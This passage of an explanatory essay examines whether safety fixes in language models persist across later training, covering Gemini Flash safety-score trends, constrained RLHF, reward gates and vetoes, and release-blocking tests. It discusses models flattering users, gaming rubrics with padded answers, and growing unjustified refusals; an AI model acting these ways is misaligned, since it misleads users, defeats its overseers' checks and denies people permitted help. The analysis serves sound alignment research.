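The cards include neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error. If a test had 1,000 prompts and two models each had a true violation rate of 10 percent, chance alone would produce a difference of at least one point nearly half the time. Most of the refusal figures since 3 Flash are smaller than one point.

But Google's tests may be more precise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) compares that model with Gemini 3 Pro, and none of the five safety, tone and refusal scores differs by more than 0.33 points. This would be unlikely if chance regularly moved the scores by a full point. If the Flash tests are equally precise, the changes of 0.25 and 0.4 points could still be noise, but 3.7 Flash's increase of 1.17 points in text violations probably isn't.

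Unjustified refusals have also risen in four releases in a row. If each release were equally likely to raise or lower them, four straight increases would happen one time in 16. This is weak evidence that the Flash models have gradually become more cautious since December 2025.

Adding up the changes across the five cards could give a badly wrong total, because Google revises its tests between cards. The technical report and the 2.5 Flash card differ by more than 11 points on the same upgrade. The five text figures sum to −7.6 points, which would nearly cancel the 8.7-point increase in the June release of 2.5 Flash if the figures were comparable.

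On the image test, Google reported a fall of 2.3 points for 3 Flash, then no change in four consecutive releases. The models may now fail the test so rarely that it could still reveal a large regression but not further improvement. Or the test may be too coarse to detect small changes.

Google's specialist teams, who manually try to provoke violations, found each of the five later models similar to or better than its predecessor on content safety. As with the assurance evaluations, the cards contain no rates, so readers can't tell whether these teams looked for the problems that the automated tests found in 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

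### From scores to rewards

Gemini's reward combines the scores of a reward model and a "Critic", Google's name for a grader model that applies rubrics. Google does not disclose how much weight each gets, or how much of either score concerns safety.

Google could have made Gemini 2.5 refuse less by giving helpfulness more weight, editing the rubrics, retraining the reward model on new comparisons, or changing the example answers used in fine-tuning. The technical report describes revising example answers when a model refuses a request that has a helpful and permissible answer, so those revisions probably account for some of the drop in refusals. Violations could therefore have risen without any change to the reward weights.

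The scores also don't show how much the new training changed the reward gap, because they give only the change in the violation rate. In the log-odds formula, a rise from 2 to 6.1 percent requires about six times as large a change in the gap as a rise from 30 to 34.1 percent, although both are increases of 4.1 points. Google would have to publish the rates themselves to make an estimate possible, and the estimate would still assume that rewards caused the whole increase.

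2.5 Flash is reasonable evidence for part of the balance view, because an earlier fix lost some of its effect when Google pursued a competing goal, whether through rewards or example answers. Google deliberately trained the model to refuse less. Helpfulness rose, and violations increased mainly in borderline creative requests, where a more permissive model would be expected to make mistakes. Google itself connects the two changes.

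Gemini 3.7 Flash is harder to explain this way. Shifting weight between helpfulness and safety should improve one of them, but both got slightly worse. New rewards for other skills could have diluted the rewards for both. The model did improve at programming, from 48.6 to 65.3 percent on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks. But training on those other skills could also have overwritten some of the model's earlier behavior, which would produce the same pattern of scores.

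A large gain in ability doesn't always change safety scores much. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1 percent of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, up from 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, while its safety scores barely moved. If Google added or reweighted rewards to achieve this, either it preserved the existing balance between rewards or the safety behavior didn't depend on a precise balance.

The multilingual results come closest to showing a fix that was later lost. Violations fell by 5.45 points in 3.6 Flash and rose by 5.4 points in 3.8 Flash, though the tests may have changed in between. If safety had lost weight in general, violations should also have risen in the main text test, but they fell slightly. The cause is more likely specific to languages other than English, such as fewer safety prompts in those languages or a grader that misses violations in them. Either would lower the effective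 weight of the safety reward in those languages. Google could check by scoring 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash on the same prompts in each language, then retraining 3.8 Flash with the safety prompts from 3.6.

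## Training methods meant to make a fix last

If Gemini 3.8 Flash lost a multilingual fix that 3.6 Flash had, Google could restore it with more safety prompts or a larger reward weight, but the next update could undo it again. Researchers have proposed several training methods that should preserve a fix more reliably. Most manage the competition between rewards better without ending it. There is little evidence that fixes survive later changes, because most experiments measured a model at the end of training and did not train it further.

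### Limits instead of fixed weights

In constrained training, the developer sets a limit on harm, and the weight on harm changes during training to enforce that limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small assistant built on Meta's first LLaMA model. Crowdworkers judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately. One network learned to score helpfulness, and another, the cost model, learned to give harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones.

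Training maximized helpfulness minus λ times cost. As it went on, a second rule updated the weight λ:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

In the third of three training rounds, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. Suppose the average cost is −1, two points over the limit. Then ln λ rises from 0 by 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, and λ becomes 1.083, so the next update to the model penalizes harm slightly more. If the average cost then drops to −4, one point under the limit, ln λ changes by 0.04 × 1.083 × (−1) = −0.043, and λ falls to 1.037. If the cost had stayed two points over the limit, λ would have reached almost 4 after ten steps, since each increase makes the next one larger.

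Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the adjustable weight alone, because the team also collected new human judgments in every round and added prompts on which the previous version had failed.

Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable weight on cost with fixed weights by training seven other models on the same kind of reward and cost, with fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4's judgments of the answers, very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable weight.

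The three rounds also offer a little evidence that the fix lasted. In the last round, the model became more helpful while most of its answers stayed safe. But the limit was active in every round, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without it in a later round.

### Still a balance, but one that adjusts

The obvious objection is that λ is a weight and the cost is a counterweight, so nothing fundamental has changed. The mathematics supports this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the constrained problem with the usual penalty for leaving the base policy. For any fixed λ, the best policy is then the exponential formula from earlier with a different reward:

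π₀(y) exp(β[R(y) − λC(y)]) / Z

In constrained training, the penalty weight λ adjusts when another reward changes, whereas a fixed weight does not. In the worked example on flattery, holding the rate at 5.5 percent required an agreement penalty of 0.6 when the older reward had a weight of 1 and user feedback had a weight of 1/2. With those two weights swapped, it required a penalty of 1.7. A penalty fixed at 1 would have been more than enough in the first case, but in the second the flattery rate would have been 19 percent. Constrained training would find both values without anyone recalculating them. It would also adjust to dilution, changes in optimization strength, and new prompts, provided that they affect the measured cost.

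The limit applies to the cost model's score, not to harm itself. In the third round, the cost model correctly classified 85.88 percent of answers as safe or unsafe. If an update makes the model more harmful in ways that the cost model misses, λ won't rise.

Another weakness of the update rule is that a small weight recovers slowly, because λ also appears on the right-hand side. Suppose a long period under the limit had reduced λ to 0.1. An average cost two points over the limit would then raise it only to 0.1008 in one step, and getting back to 1 would take more than 100 steps. A training update that added a conflicting reward could do a lot of damage in that time. Dai and colleagues avoided the problem by resetting λ to 1 or 0.5 at the start of each round.

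### Newer constrained methods

Later work keeps the basic procedure and changes the details. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a broad class of these methods as versions of one loop that updates the model and then the weights on the reward terms. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for λ in models that also process images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which is simpler but must be large enough to outweigh any rewards a later update adds.

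In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to obey their system prompts by requiring an average obedience score of at least 0.7. A judge model scored obedience from 0 to 1 and, in a separate query, scored how well the answer served the user. Their rule increases the weight on obedience in proportion to the shortfall, so a small weight rises as quickly as a large one. The weight can fall to zero once the model meets the target.

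They tested five small models on prompts in which the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. These are the scores for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Training | Obedience to system prompt | Usefulness to user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Obedience reward only | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Usefulness reward only | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Usefulness, with a limit on obedience | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Four of the five models scored 0.70 for obedience on these prompts and the fifth scored 0.68. The method therefore reached its target with almost no margin, as one would expect from a weight that shrinks as soon as the model complies. Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with a fixed weighted sum of the two rewards, so the results don't show that adjusting the weight was better than choosing a good fixed weight.

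A limit on an average can also miss serious failures. If an update makes responses to five of 100 safety prompts much worse and leaves the rest unchanged, the average may barely move. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists several successors to Safe RLHF. One of them, HC-RLHF (2025), replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee of safety.

### Keeping a limit in force during later training

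Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) test persistence most directly in *Beyond Average Safety*. They assume a developer has already trained a model to be safe and now wants to fine-tune it for something else. The developer keeps a set of safe example answers and allows at most 5 percent of them to become less likely than before by more than a small amount (0.1 in log-probability) during the new training.

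Before each training step, the method calculates how the planned change would affect the stored answers. If the change stays within the limit, training proceeds normally. If not, the method makes the smallest correction that brings the change within the limit. The correction works like a weight on safety, but the method recalculates it at every step and sets it to zero when safety isn't at risk.

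The researchers first trained three models on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, mixed with an ordinary task. This is a much harsher test than a normal product update. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and solving grade-school math problems:

| Model | Harmful answers after reviews | Accuracy on reviews | Harmful answers after math | Accuracy on math |
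|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning with the limit | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The limit preserved the model's safety almost exactly. It did little harm to performance on the reviews, but it prevented most of the improvement in math that ordinary fine-tuning achieved. None of the seven other methods in the comparison produced a large gain in math while keeping the original level of safety either.

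The other two models are weaker evidence because the initial safety training had made them more harmful, according to the automatic classifier. Harmfulness rose from 43.4 to 54.6 percent for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3 to 78.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and Entesari and Fazlyab's method kept both models near those higher levels. The method preserves whatever behavior the model already had, so it can protect a fix only if the fix worked.

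Unlike adjusting reward weights, this approach addresses the problem of new examples overwriting a fix. But it roughly doubles the time each training step takes, and it checks the probability of stored answers rather than what the model now writes. It protects the fix only in updates where the developer uses it. A developer could leave out the limit by accident, just as Anthropic left out a safety dataset when training an early version of Claude Opus 4.

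### Gates and vetoes

A gate is a rule that decides which reward counts, or whether any reward counts at all. Meta used one in 2023 for the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). It had one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, and instead of adding their scores it chose between them. The safety score counted if staff had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise the helpfulness score counted. Some hypothetical scores show the effect:

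| Prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Not tagged | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Not tagged | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Not tagged | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The two scores have no relative weight that a later update could change. If Meta had doubled every helpfulness score, the unsafe answer in the third row would still have earned 0.10. The last row shows the method's main weakness. On Meta's safety test, 89 percent of the answers below the cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55 percent of all unsafe answers. The other 45 percent could earn full credit for helpfulness if their prompts had no tag. On tagged prompts, helpfulness didn't count, so a flat refusal could score as well as a safe and useful answer.

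Current systems often build gates from explicit rules. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, includes a baseline that multiplies a task-completion score by yes-or-no checks. For a harmful request, the agent earns a reward only if it refuses and uses no tools. For a sensitive request, it must use tools, and only those on a safe list. OpenAI's safe-completions method similarly multiplies a graded helpfulness score by a graded safety score.

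*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a veto to a rubric. An answer normally earns the share of criteria that it meets, but if it breaks any rule marked "Resist", it earns nothing, however many criteria the rubric has. Without the veto, breaking one rule would lower the reward by a tenth of the maximum in a rubric of ten criteria, and by only a twentieth in a rubric of twenty.

Li and colleagues also argue that a fixed rubric won't stay reliable, because the model finds new ways to satisfy the wording without meeting its intent. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of answers padded with filler to meet a criterion for completeness. CARE therefore compares the highest-scoring answer at each training step with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If a judge model finds that the high score comes from a trick, it rewrites the criterion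 or adds a new Resist rule. Of the methods the team compared, only CARE's answers kept improving against the GPT-4.1 references throughout 300 steps. This is evidence of stability only within a single run in which a judge kept revising the rules.

Gates can also stop training from making progress. *What Broke & Why* recommends gating rewards for good conduct behind a correct answer instead of adjusting weights, and reports that this stopped its agent from neglecting correctness. This worked because the correctness score gave partial credit. If almost every attempt fails, the gate blocks almost every reward, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. A veto would likewise block every reward if the habit it targets appeared in every answer.

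A gate protects a fix only from the rewards placed behind it. In the flattery example, suppose a gate gives every flattering answer a reward of 0 while honest answers earn 0.8. With β at 2, the flattery rate falls from 30 to 8 percent. If a later update adds user feedback at a weight of 1/2 outside the gate, the rate rises to 22 percent, because the new reward partly offsets the 0.8 advantage of honest answers. If the developer puts the new reward behind the gate, flattering answers still earn nothing and the fix holds. A developer who relies on a gate therefore has to check whether each new reward is behind it, which is easier than working out the reward's weight.

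### Training separate policies

Another proposal keeps the rewards separate during training. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns the behavior any of the rewards would penalize. The policies share one network and differ in a short learned prefix. To generate each token, the system takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) and subtracts a fraction of the negative policy's logits.

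The training method PRISM did slightly better than GRPO and GDPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on prompts from HH-RLHF, it scored 3.14 for helpfulness and 4.15 for harmlessness, while the best results from the other methods were 3.03 and 4.03. A result on tool use is more relevant to dilution. When the researchers added rewards for format and length to one for correctness, correctness stayed nearly the same with PRISM but clearly fell with GDPO.

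In theory, though, a weighted sum of the rewards, with an extra penalty for failing any of them, would produce the same combined policy. Liang and colleagues derive their method from that formula. The positive weights minus the negative weight must equal 1, so a developer who adds a policy still has to reduce the weights of the others or strengthen the negative one, but does so when using the model rather than when training it.

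Changing the weights is still helpful. If a new policy for user approval brought flattery back, the developer could immediately give the honesty policy more weight, without retraining. The team showed that raising a policy's weight improved the behavior it was trained for. But the policies share parameters, so training one could damage another. The experiments with one, two and three rewards were separate runs, so they don't show what happens to a finished safety policy when a later update trains only the other policies.

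### Whether prohibitions last longer than preferences

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should rely less on what people prefer and more on what they reject. Which of two answers is better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they need, and no finite set of comparisons captures all of that. Models therefore learn rough substitutes for quality, such as agreement with the user. According to Cheng, prohibitions are separate, checkable and stable, and each new one narrows the range of allowed answers without permitting anything an earlier one ruled out.

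If this were right, fixes that consist of prohibitions would accumulate instead of competing. Cheng cites methods that train only on bad answers and do about as well as standard reinforcement learning, including one for mathematics that penalizes wrong solutions without rewarding correct ones. These results show that negative feedback can be enough to teach a behavior, but not that the behavior lasts. Cheng's paper is a position paper and has no experiments of its own.

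Prohibitions can conflict. "Do not help with weapons" conflicts with "do not refuse legitimate chemistry questions" whenever a question could serve either a weapons project or a legitimate purpose. Many prohibitions also depend on context. For example, whether praise counts as flattery depends on whether the work is good.

In training, a prohibition becomes a penalty of some size, which a later reward can outweigh and later fine-tuning can weaken. Cheng also argues as if a trained prohibition were a fixed rule.

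The argument is more convincing if the veto applies only to rules that a program or a reliable grader can check, such as a ban on invented citations. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and proposes keeping that training separate from the vetoes. This could prevent some cases in which training on a general preference score makes a model tend to agree with users.

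### Teaching the reasons for a rule

A model that learned why a rule exists might apply it in situations its training examples didn't cover and keep applying it after the examples changed. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an early step in this direction, but its fine-tuning used the rewritten answers, not the critiques, so the assistant learned mainly from the results of the reasoning.

*SafeGRPO* (2025) more directly rewards the reasoning of models that handle both text and images. The model's reasoning has to include labels for the safety of its input. One reward depends on whether the labels are correct, and another on whether the final answer is consistent with them. The model can earn these rewards only if its response has the required format.

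OpenAI has also moved toward explaining its rules. When it reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026, it replaced much of the detailed style guidance with five broad values, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It also said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter, though this plan doesn't show that the resulting behavior would last.

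Understanding alone may not protect a fix. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, refusals weakened even though the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones internally. By analogy, a model might still be able to explain a rule it no longer follows. Rewarding consistency between reasoning and answers, as *SafeGRPO* does, should strengthen the link between recognizing harm and refusing, but further training could weaken it again.

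A developer could run a fairly small experiment to test whether training on reasons makes a fix last longer. It would train one copy of a model on good answers alone and another on the same answers with reasons, until both had the same violation rate. It would then fine-tune both copies on the same harmless data and measure the rates again. If the rate rose less in the copy trained on reasons, including on topics the reasons never mentioned, that would be good evidence that reasons help. Adding a reward that favored the bad behavior would make the test harder and closer to the case the balance view describes.

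### Tests that can block a release

The last safeguard operates outside training. After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. Before that, it had used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track progress than to stop a release. It said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its review process and to let some users try certain models early and give feedback.

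A release test can catch a failed fix regardless of whether a new reward outweighed an old one, new examples overwrote the behavior, or someone forgot a dataset. No reward can outweigh the test unless the developer also trains on it. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5, so an independent check would need different prompts and preferably a different grader.

The test needs enough prompts to detect gradual losses. Under the more realistic estimate of users' bias, adding user feedback raised flattery from 5.5 to 7.7 percent. A developer who tests each version on 1,000 prompts would often notice that difference, which is about twice its standard error. With 200 prompts, it is less than one standard error, and the developer would usually dismiss it as noise.

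A release rule can also miss gradual drift if it compares each model only with its predecessor. Unjustified refusals rose in four successive Gemini Flash releases, by at most 1.1 percentage points each time. A rule that blocked any release more than 2 points worse than its predecessor would have allowed all four, although the total rise is about 3 points if the tests are comparable. A fixed limit, or a comparison with the best earlier version, would prevent this kind of drift.

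Developers also have to act on what their tests find. xAI released Grok 4.1 even though its measured sycophancy rate was roughly three times Grok 4's. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant after it did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. That may have been reasonable for such a small decline, but it shows that a measured regression doesn't automatically stop a launch. OpenAI's promise is voluntary, and OpenAI didn't specify in its post how much worse a model may get.

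A test covers only what someone thought to measure. OpenAI acknowledged that "our evals won't catch everything" and that it would learn of some problems only from real use. For instance, it had little reason to test for goblin metaphors before its models started using them.
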